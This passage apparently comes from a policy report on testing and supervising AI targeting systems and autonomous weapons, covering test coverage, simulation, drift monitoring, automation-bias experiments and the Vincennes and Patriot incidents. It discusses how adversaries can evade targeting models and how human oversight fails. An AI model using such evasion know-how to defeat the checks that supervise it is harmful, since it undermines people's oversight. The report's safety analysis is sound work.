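No engineer expects a weapon to fail in every unfamiliar situation. On the reasonable assumption that it fails in at most a tenth of them, the bound falls to about 2%, but nearly all of that 2% depends on the assumption, and the tests hardly affect it. The bound would fall further, to about 1.1%, if the tests were extended to new conditions, or the weapon's use was restricted, until only 1% of encounters were unfamiliar. This would not require an assumption about how often the weapon fails in unfamiliar situations.

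Testers cannot try every combination of conditions a weapon might meet. The Department of Defense guidebook lists weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces as conditions that vary, and estimates that the combinations could easily number in the billions to trillions. Twelve factors with six settings each already give more than two billion combinations, which would take a simulator about 69 years to run at one trial a second. Testers can instead choose trials so that every pair of settings from different factors occurs together at least once, which in this example takes fewer than a hundred trials. They would then have a chance of catching a model that fails in snow at dusk, but could easily miss one that fails in those conditions only when the vehicle is towing a trailer.

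An enemy has a strong incentive to make the untested share larger. He can do this without understanding the model, by seeing which of his vehicles survive and copying whatever they have in common. A disguise that was rare or absent in the trials can then become common in the field, as with drab paint in the earlier drone simulation.

Disguise of this kind mostly protects the enemy's own vehicles. Civilians are in more danger when the enemy moves its forces into ordinary traffic or sets up decoys beside houses, because the weapon then operates among people and objects that the tests may not have included.

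Users also change the conditions when they put a weapon to new uses. One example in the guidebook is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. Those crews could watch the target and adapt, whereas an autonomous weapon would apply its old target profile to the new use.

### Why proof is hard, and what simulation can add

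Engineers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program has a precisely stated property for every permitted input, not just the sample they tested. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions that June, notes that these methods are hard to apply to AI systems, especially probabilistic ones.

The main obstacle to a proof is stating what to prove. "The model marks an object as a launcher only if it is one" is clear in English, but a proof would need a definition of a launcher in terms of pixel values that held for every angle, season and coat of paint. Engineers who could write that definition would not need a learned model. A proof can also require a lot of computation. In one common type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given image, and a proof may have to deal with many of the possible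 on/off patterns. A network with 100 units has up to 2^100 patterns, or about 10^30. Better methods of proof can reduce the computation, but engineers would still need the definition.

Engineers can sometimes prove that, for one particular image, no change in brightness below a certain size will alter the model's label, though that label may already be wrong. They can also surround the model with conventional code and prove, for example, that this code blocks any attack outside set coordinates or after a set time. If the weapon's position data are right, the coordinate limit confines mistakes to one area, but it does not make them less likely there.

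Simulation can't prove how a weapon will behave in the real world, but it is good at finding failures. If a simulated weapon attacks buses whenever the sun is low, testers can stage that scene on a range with the real sensor and see whether the fault occurs there too. A clean record in simulation is much weaker evidence that the weapon is safe. A million runs without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate, but only within the simulation. If only 30 live trials have checked the simulation against reality, those trials alone are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, therefore wants testers to pair digital models with live data that validate and update them.

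Governments disagree about how much simulation to require. An unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that Ukraine called evaluation in realistic simulations pivotal, and that Mexico and Australia also wanted realistic simulations in the text. The United Kingdom thought simulations were unnecessary when other evidence could show how a weapon would perform.

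Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, argues in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the same group, that realistic simulations can indicate the behaviour only of simpler, deterministic weapons. Randomness alone is not much of an obstacle, because testers can rerun a scene many times and count the outcomes. The campaign's point about complexity is stronger, because the more a weapon's behaviour depends on small details of its surroundings, the more of those details the simulator must reproduce correctly.

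### Monitoring after fielding

Testers can keep collecting evidence once a system is in service. Drift detection software compares incoming data with the training data, perhaps by the brightness of the images or the spread of the model's scores, and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. It is practical in wartime because nobody has to know the correct answers. It could have given an early warning about snow in Ukraine. But a change in the inputs doesn't mean the outputs are wrong, and a harmless change such as a new camera can set off the alarm. Drift detection may also miss a change in what the images mean if they look the same, for example when lorries used by the army go back to carrying vegetables for civilians.

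To investigate a suspected error, a military needs a log of the sensor data, the model version, the model's score and the operator's actions. The Department of Defense manual calls for test organizations to support automatic alerts and ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version. It also calls for programme managers to define in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. The guidebook adds user reports and teams that keep trying to break the fielded system.

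Monitoring is harder when a system changes in service without an official update. The guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might then affect how it crosses any brown terrain. Test results for a system that learns in this way describe it only as it was when tested. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of the ships in an area, mixing its own inferences with observations, and passes it from one watch to the next. Nobody has changed the software, so nothing triggers a retest, yet the agent now acts on memories it did not have during testing. Where such uncertainty remains, they recommend setting conditions under which test evidence expires and making someone responsible for that evidence.

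If monitoring reveals a serious problem, the military can restrict the system, restore an earlier version or withdraw it, but by then the system has already failed in real attacks. Human Rights Watch therefore does not consider withdrawal a sufficient safeguard. Commanders who cannot anticipate what a system will do lack the information that the law requires them to have before they attack, even if no civilian dies.

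### Why war gives poor feedback

An army can count errors only if someone finds out what the right answer was. When a driverless car hits someone, there is a damaged car and usually a police report and witnesses. After an air strike, the attackers often cannot reach the site, so they judge the result from the air, perhaps with the same kind of sensor that misled them. A burnt-out pickup looks much the same from above whether it carried fighters or farm workers. Survivors may have nobody to report to, or may fear the army that attacked them. The enemy may hide its losses. Even when a survivor comes forward, as in the Syrian case described earlier, the military may reject the account.

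Errors can come to light slowly. Suppose investigators confirm one wrong strike in ten. On average, the army will have carried out ten wrong strikes by the time it confirms the first. If it needs three confirmed cases before it suspects the model rather than bad luck, the average is 30.

False records of who was killed do more damage than missing ones. If analysts record every dead man of fighting age as a combatant, many mistaken killings will be logged as successes. Engineers who retrain the model on that log will teach it to repeat the mistake, and its measured accuracy will rise. Human Rights Watch raises a related concern that a weak inference from a decision-support system may not look weak to the person who uses it or in later reports.

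Battle also gives better feedback on some questions than on others. Video can show whether a drone hit the vehicle it was aiming at, and a radar that is still transmitting has evidently survived. It is harder to find out who was in the vehicle. Experience in battle is therefore likely to improve a weapon's aim and its recognition of equipment faster than its ability to tell civilians from fighters.

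### Whether fielding outpaces testing

Human Rights Watch argues in a June 2026 briefing that militaries are adopting AI faster than anyone can reliably and independently test it, and that the battlefield has become a testing ground. The briefing covers decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. Attackers need to know how a system will behave to meet their legal duties. When testing falls behind, Human Rights Watch argues, militaries lack adequate information both to review a system's legality and to decide whether to attack.

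The organization welcomes gradual improvement, but not through trials on real people. It adds that data from one war may not be suitable for testing a system meant for another. It wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have put safeguards in place.

Militaries publish little about their tests, so much of the briefing's evidence is about the speed of adoption. Britain announced a digital targeting system called ASGARD in October 2024, signed contracts in January 2025 and used a prototype at a NATO exercise about four months later. An exercise is a sort of test, so this timetable alone does not show that testing fell behind.

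The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual left out generative AI because the test procedures were not mature. Yet US targeting in the 2026 war against Iran reportedly involved language models, which are a form of generative AI. The department's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems also leaves out decision aids that take no physical action.

The testers are also short of resources. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reports that the Pentagon's test office described gaps in the facilities, tools and expertise needed to deal with technologies such as AI. That office later lost more than half its staff, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress,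 found that the Pentagon's policies did not fully reflect leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. These reports make it hard to assume that the Pentagon tested every targeting system well, though they don't show that it tested any particular one badly.

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software, would make a programme plan for these problems. They traced two invented programmes through the pathway's planning phase. The first, Targeting AI, combines optical images, radar and intelligence from intercepted signals into target recommendations for a person to decide on. The second, included for comparison, is a conventional programme that plans fuel-efficient flights. They rated the official guidance on five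 concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

Lugo and Davis found that, for Targeting AI, only the guidance on testing was explicit, and only when they read the core rules together with separate guidance on AI. The guidance on data, on security and traceability, on management after fielding and on human oversight was partial. For instance, a programme office must plan for monitoring, but no standard threshold determines when drift calls for retraining or a new approval. Lugo and Davis warn that staff might treat a significantly changed model as a routine software update. The rules also do not clearly require records that link a fielded release to its data and training settings. Without those records, investigators may be unable to explain a targeting failure.

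The Pentagon has extensive principles on human oversight, but the pathway does not require anyone to check, at any fixed point before development begins, that people will be able to supervise and override the system. The same rules were generally adequate for the flight planner, whose calculations an operator can check against known inputs.

One author assigned all the ratings. The study looked at planning guidance for an imaginary programme, so a real office could do better or worse. The gaps still matter, because an office could follow the pathway correctly and field a targeting system without having decided what drop in performance would make it stop using the system.

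### Bounded tasks and fast improvement

Testers can answer much of this by arguing that they do not need to show that a weapon works everywhere if commanders will use it only for a limited task. A munition that attacks a few known types of radar, in one area and for two hours, will meet far fewer kinds of situation than one that hunts lorries across a whole country. Limiting the task reduces *q* in the formula, which more trials under the old conditions cannot do.

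Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI agents in command systems, such as those in Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026 to scan intelligence and present commanders with options. They find that the documented test methods cannot support broad claims about how such systems will behave. But they think mature methods could support narrower claims about a bounded mission, software-enforced limits and the measured variation between runs.

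This reply is sound as long as someone can check that the weapon is being used within its limits. A commander can verify the coordinates, time and season, and a weapon can be programmed not to operate outside set values for them. Neither can easily verify that every vehicle in the area is military, especially in a city, where the same coordinates may contain a command post in the morning and people queuing for bread in the afternoon.

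The testers also argue that speed can make systems safer. CNAS calls for repeated testing that keeps pace with the technology, and wants operators to work with developers from early on, when errors are cheapest to fix. The Department of Defense guidebook points out that some problems emerge only in real operations, so an army that keeps testing after acceptance will find faults it would otherwise miss, and can retrain its models promptly, as the Maven team did for Ukraine. Delay also carries risks, because an army that waits for better evidence about a new system will keep using its old methods, whose error rate it may never have measured.

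Frequent updates make it harder to build up evidence, however. Each update produces a new model, and the old model's clean trials are evidence for the new one only on the assumption that the update did no harm. If a team updates its model every week and can run 50 live trials a week, those trials alone cannot show that the version in service fails less than about 6% of the time. Automated tests can rerun thousands of stored and simulated cases overnight to check that known errors have not returned. To find new errors, the team depends on reports from the field, which are much more likely to reveal that the model missed a tank than that it marked a farmer as a fighter.

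## What a human supervisor can catch

When testing has missed an error, only the supervisor can still stop it before the strike. The catch rate is the share of a system's wrong target selections that its supervisors stop in time, and putting a person in charge does not guarantee any particular rate. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present a framework for supervising AI in high-risk settings such as hospitals. They judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

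### Four steps before the strike

Suppose a decision-support system labels a removal van as a launcher and recommends a strike. The supervisor must first notice a sign that something is wrong, such as a sofa on the pavement. They must then diagnose the problem, since the sofa could mean that the van belongs to a removal firm or that soldiers have disguised a launcher. Next, they must decide whether the doubt is serious enough to call off the attack and, if it is, intervene by rejecting the recommendation. If an autonomous weapon is already in flight, the supervisor must send an abort command, and the weapon must receive it in time.

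An error gets through if any of the steps fails. In an invented example, a supervisor notices 90% of wrong selections, correctly diagnoses 80% of those, decides to stop 90% of the ones correctly diagnosed, and succeeds in 90% of the attempts. The catch rate is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 58%. Perfect diagnosis would raise it only to about 73%.

All four steps also have to finish before the last moment at which anyone can stop the attack:

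*t*(notice) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(decide) + *t*(intervene) < time available.

Air-defence crews may have less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire, as a US Patriot crew did when it shot down a British jet in 2003. ARI, an American advocacy group, cites research, including a laboratory study of automated driving, which found that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of what is going on and keep learning more until about seven. But a driver only has to see where the other cars are. A weapon's supervisor might notice the sofa within seven seconds, but would probably not have time to find out whose van it is.

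With decision support, the supervisor usually has more time because the software waits for an answer. But the target may drive away in the meantime, and the commander may be impatient.

### Information the model did not use

A supervisor who sees the same image as the model can still catch some errors, because people and models make different mistakes. ARI mentions experiments in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit sign, though a person would still see a stop sign. Similarly, an analyst who glances at the image will probably notice if the model has labelled a combine harvester as a launcher.

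An image can also mislead both the model and the supervisor. From directly above, a ladder on a van's roof may look like a launch rail to anyone. If seven out of ten wrong selections come from images that would also mislead a person, a supervisor who sees only the model's images can catch at most three, however long the review lasts. To catch the others, the supervisor needs information the model did not use, such as a side view, earlier footage, a list of protected buildings or a patrol's report.

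The independent information a supervisor needs to confirm a target may not exist. A reviewer who has only the phone records that Lavender used can check that the software read them correctly, but finding out whether a man is a fighter or a fighter's brother requires a source who knows him.

### Approving each attack or watching many

A human in the loop examines selections one at a time, but a human on the loop may be watching many weapons at once.

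Suppose a supervisor watches ten loitering munitions and looks at each video feed in turn for 6 seconds, so a full round takes a minute. A munition strikes 15 seconds after it selects a target. The supervisor needs 6 seconds to recognize a wrong target and another 4 to send the abort command. They must therefore turn to the right feed within 5 seconds of the selection. The chance of that is 5 in 60, or about 8%, even for a supervisor who never misjudges a target.

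An alarm at each selection would bring the supervisor to the right feed immediately, and the 10 seconds of work would then fit into the 15 available. But if two munitions select targets at the same moment, the supervisor finishes with the second after 20 seconds, after it has already struck. Munitions searching the same area are likely to select targets at nearly the same time, for example when a convoy comes into view.

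Requiring approval for every attack avoids this problem, but people can still approve attacks out of habit. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (Military Times, 2026), an opinion article, argues that it is a design failure to give a person no function except approving a machine's actions, because nobody can concentrate on a job that consists mostly of doing nothing.

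### How many reviewers it takes

If a proper review takes 20 minutes and the software recommends 100 targets an hour, each hour's recommendations take 2,000 minutes to review, so the unit needs 34 reviewers to keep up. A single reviewer would have 36 seconds for each target.

Even 34 reviewers would be too few in practice. Together they can review 102 targets an hour, so a burst of 20 extra recommendations would create a backlog that takes ten hours to clear. Covering the whole day in three shifts would take 102 people, without allowing for meals or illness.

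*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System and about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people. Army leaders hope that firing units will be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people did nothing but review these decisions, they could spend 72 seconds on each. If each review took 20 minutes, the army would need 334 people.

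CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says the system can speed up targeting decisions without losing analytical rigour. During the Iran war, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, similarly promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI turned hours or days of work into seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026).

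Whether both parts of that promise can hold depends on which tasks the software speeds up. Without Maven, staff collect data, request permission and match munitions to targets by hand, and doing these tasks faster need not endanger anyone. Finding out who is inside a building is different, because the delay may give someone time to discover a family there. Militaries rarely publish how long their reviewers spend on this, and accounts conflict over how long Israeli officers spent on Lavender's recommendations.

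A unit can cover more recommendations with the same reviewers by sorting them first. If the reviewers glance at all 100 for 30 seconds each and fully review only the ten most doubtful, the work takes 250 minutes, which five people can do in an hour. This protects civilians only if the wrong recommendations are among those ten. A unit that uses the model's own confidence scores to choose them will miss the errors the model made with high confidence, like those of the Air Force program that was about 90% confident and right a quarter of the time.

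### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong output, or missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces it to three sources: the user's experience and confidence, the design of the system, and the organization's training and rules. Even a diligent supervisor can therefore be biased. For example, an officer instructed to trust the system unless there is clear evidence against it will approve many errors by following orders.

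Some of the clearest measurements come from radiology, where people also search complicated images with a computer's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the results show how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how they perform with a real product.

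Missed alerts can do as much damage. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another experiment, in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. The readers also looked at these images less closely. Similarly, if a targeting system that marks civilians near a target overlooks a family in a courtyard, the operator might not search the courtyard.

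The size of the effect varies widely. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong automated diagnoses of a heart-rhythm disorder in a quarter of cases. The bias also appears with newer systems. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomized trial that found it in physicians who used a language model. These figures cannot be applied directly to targeting, but they make it unsafe to assume that an expert will overrule a machine whenever it is wrong.

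The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output when it is right. The crew of the US cruiser Vincennes made this mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian. It is less clear whether special operators in Somalia made it when they disconnected Maven, since more than half of its early detections there were wrong.

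If a supervisor rejects a correct recommendation to attack, the army usually misses a target, but rejecting a correct warning about civilians can get people killed. An assessment of supervisors therefore has to count both kinds of mistake and record what the machine advised. The catch rate is not enough on its own, because a supervisor who refuses every attack would catch 100% of the mistaken recommendations to attack and still be of no use to the army.

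### Why a more reliable machine can be harder to supervise

People are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. Their skills also fade, and *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* warns that people who rely on automation may be unprepared when they have to take over from it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita give the example of Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. He wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

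Supervisors miss errors partly because they see so few. At 100 recommendations an hour, a model that is wrong once in ten times makes ten errors an hour, so its supervisor has frequent chances to practise catching them. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 times, it makes one error every ten hours, and the supervisor may finish a shift without seeing any. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

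Deferring to a good machine is also often reasonable. Suppose a model makes 1,000 selections and 10 of them are wrong. A supervisor judges each one independently and is right 90% of the time. The supervisor will object to 9 of the 10 wrong selections, but also to 99 of the 990 correct ones. When the two disagree, the machine is therefore right 11 times out of 12. A supervisor who learns this from experience and starts to defer will be right more often overall, but will no longer catch any of the wrong selections.

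To keep the 90% catch rate, the army has to accept 99 mistaken objections to get 9 justified ones. That may be worthwhile if an objection only means a second look at a parked vehicle, but it could be fatal during a missile attack on a ship.

Better models are still worth having. If the model's error rate falls from 10% to 1% while the share of errors the supervisor catches falls from 80% to 20%, the share of selections that end in a wrong strike falls from 2% to 0.8%. That improvement comes entirely from the model, and the share would have fallen to 0.2% if the supervisor had still caught 80% of errors.

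### Experiments on aircraft identification

Few experiments have measured automation bias in a military task. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft with obscured features, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

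Among people with the least background in AI, about 20% changed their answer after AI advice. The share rose to 25% among those with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. These figures include cases where changing the answer was the right thing to do. Confidence also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

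In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Their main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

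| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of trials analysed | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, share of trials analysed | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |

The rates of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the analysed trials, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%) come from a statistical model of the 870 trials in which the AI was wrong. The model adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge and opinions of AI. These adjusted rates are more relevant to supervision because they measure how often people go along with the AI when it is wrong.

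Even so, these figures probably understate how easily the AI misled people, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the participant's first answer already agreed with the AI. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, one would expect about 524 trials if none were excluded, close to the 516 analysed. Participants who started with the same wrong answer as the AI had nothing to change, so they did not count as following it. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were equally accurate, wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's.

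The same way of counting makes the figures on rejected advice hard to use. If the AI was right in about half the trials, participants "rejected" its correct advice around 90% of the time. Many must have kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The figures therefore do not show that cadets turn down nearly half of all good advice.

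Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In real life, a tested system should deserve more trust. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result also shows that a reassuring label can make people easier to mislead.

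The cadets' training may explain why they did better than the public, but the study cannot prove it. An accuracy of 52% is close to chance when there are two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets were also volunteers from one selective institution, and more of them had studied science or engineering. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and before AI chatbots became widespread.

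It is also uncertain how well the result applies to war. The participants were cadets, not serving operators, and none of them was tired, frightened or responsible for a death. The AI gave wrong advice far more often than any system an army would knowingly field, so the experiment could not show how people respond after months of good advice. Participants gave an initial answer before they saw the recommendation, whereas an operator often sees the recommendation first. The experiment also did not test missed alerts, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer.

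### Remedies and the evidence for them

Training has some experimental support. *Check the box!*, an article on AI in recruitment, describes a flight-simulator study in which a control group did worse than people who had learned about automation bias and been told to verify the system. In another simulator study, making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. But when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms, so expertise is only a partial defence. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a brief introduction to AI could even make people rely on it more. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards, with requalification where appropriate, and cite criticism that Patriot crews had practised "rote drills" instead of judgement.

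Independent verification addresses the cause more directly. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that explanations of an AI's output often fail to improve decisions, but that people who put more effort into checking the output are less complacent about wrong recommendations. An army could hide the model's label until the analyst has recorded a judgement, or require confirmation from a source that the model did not use.

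A second reviewer is not necessarily independent. *Check the box!* describes a simulator study in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Two officers who look at the same labelled image may just reassure each other. Showing one of them the image without the label would probably help more, though I know of no targeting force that has published a trial of this.

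Planted errors are false recommendations that the army mixes in with the real ones. They give supervisors of a reliable system something to catch, and Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that this should keep them more alert. They also let the army measure the catch rate during real work. If two of every 100 recommendations are planted errors, a team that reviews 100 an hour will see 100 planted errors in 50 hours. If it catches 80 of them, its catch rate is about 80%, give or take 8 percentage points.

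Testing supervisors with false target recommendations has drawbacks. Supervisors may learn to recognize the false ones, and reviewing them takes time away from real targets. The software must also ensure that a false recommendation can never reach a weapon, even if a supervisor approves it.

Displays of uncertainty have weaker support. If the confidence scores are calibrated, a low score can direct the operator's attention to a doubtful case. Under distribution shift, however, the model may give a wrong answer a high score, which discourages review when it is most needed. The cadets' response to the "extensively tested" label suggests that operators would trust such a display whether or not it was reliable. When the model is confidently wrong, a separate warning that the input looks unlike the training data would be more useful, because it does not depend on the model's confidence.

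A commander can base workload limits on how long a review takes. If it takes 20 minutes, the commander can cap each reviewer at three targets an hour and let the rest wait. The medical findings on fatigue and simultaneous tasks support shorter shifts and fewer duties, but they do not establish where the limits should be. AI can also add to the work. In the experiment that AuntMinnie describes, readers spent 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more AI prompts, compared with 25 seconds on those with none.

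ARI wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. ARI presents the rule as necessary but not sufficient for meaningful oversight. Five seconds would be enough for an attentive operator to stop an obvious mistake but not to consult another source, and an operator watching ten weapons might spend that time looking at the wrong one.

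Armies can also test operators together with the machine, at the pace and shift length they will face in the field. Testers should include wrong recommendations, missing alerts and correct recommendations, and record how often the operators respond correctly to each. If an operator catches 59 wrong recommendations in a row, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that the operator catches at least 95% of errors of that kind under those conditions. The army would need to repeat the test after a major update, since operators may have learned to watch for mistakes that the new model no longer makes.

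Someone should also look for patterns that no individual reviewer can see. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time supervision of single outputs from systemic supervision, in which people examine a system's behaviour over many cases and can have it retrained or redesigned. For example, an analyst who finds that reviewers rejected six strikes in a month on vans with ladders on their roofs can have the model withdrawn before a less attentive reviewer approves a seventh.

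Supervisors may catch errors that testers have not thought of, because a person can recognize a wedding party even if nobody warned them that the model might mistake one for a column of fighters. But testers cannot measure how often supervisors would catch such errors at 36 seconds a target, because they can plant only the errors they have thought of.

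## What happened when supervised systems were used in war

The best-documented failures of supervised weapons predate machine-learning weapons. After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, and after Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003, official investigators could study recordings and question the crews. For Gaza and Iran, the public has mostly anonymous accounts, official denials and the findings of outsiders who have not seen the military's files. Much of the information about Ukraine's drones comes from their manufacturers and the two armies.

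### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that gathers radar tracks and transponder replies and displays them to the crew. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, found that Aegis had recorded the flight accurately. The airliner was climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. Aegis did not determine whether aircraft were civilian, but its data suggested that this one was.

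The captain, Will Rogers, was responsible for deciding whether to fire. He did so less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. The large screen in front of him did not show the plane's altitude. Operators could read it on smaller displays, but they had to compare successive readings to tell whether the plane was climbing or descending.

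One operator saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left his equipment pointed at the airport where Flight 655 had just taken off, so the code probably came from another aircraft on the ground there. Crew members then called out that the plane was descending and gaining speed, but the recordings showed it still climbing. An officer said aloud that the plane might be a commercial airliner. The ship's radio warnings got no reply, and Rogers fired two missiles.

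Supervision failed here even though the machine had supplied the correct data. O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The case is an imperfect example of algorithm aversion, because nobody aboard looked at the correct data and chose to disregard it. According to Fogarty's report, people who expected an attack unconsciously fitted the data to that expectation, which the report called "scenario fulfillment".

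The captain of the Sides, a US frigate nearby, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. The available information was therefore good enough for at least one supervisor to reach the right judgment, though he was not in the middle of a gun battle. Testing the radar by itself would not have exposed the problem, but a trial with a full crew, a surface fight and an ambiguous aircraft might have shown that people lost track of the aircraft's altitude.

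### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them by their flight path and other data, using rules that people wrote. It can launch interceptors automatically or wait for an operator's approval. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members. A US F-16 pilot later fired at a Patriot radar that had locked onto his aircraft, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot.

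Patriot classified the Tornado, which was returning to its base in Kuwait, as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry (2004), the classification rules were based on such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was thought to have, and were broad enough to include a descending jet. The Tornado's transponder should have identified it as friendly but did not respond, probably because of a power failure.

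The crew therefore saw the symbol for a missile that appeared to be coming at them. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they lacked the wider picture of air traffic that other units had. They had trained to recognize threats in general, but not to spot false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had held their fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

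US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that Patriot had mistaken the Hornet for an Iraqi ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives a fuller account. After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When a false missile track appeared on 2 April, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, but did not order anyone to fire. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready.

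Testing had already revealed one of the weaknesses, but the army failed to act on it. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that Patriot's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

Supervision failed partly because Patriot's procedures, as the panel described them, were largely automatic and operators were trained to trust the software. That makes sense under a barrage of missiles, but Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The panel pointed out that about 60 Patriot units could have had millions of encounters with friendly aircraft, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen eventually.

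Patriot let almost every friendly aircraft pass, but targets were so rare that friendly aircraft still made up 2 of the 11 objects it engaged. The other nine were missiles. The panel recommended involving operators more and supporting them with new software, displays and training.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

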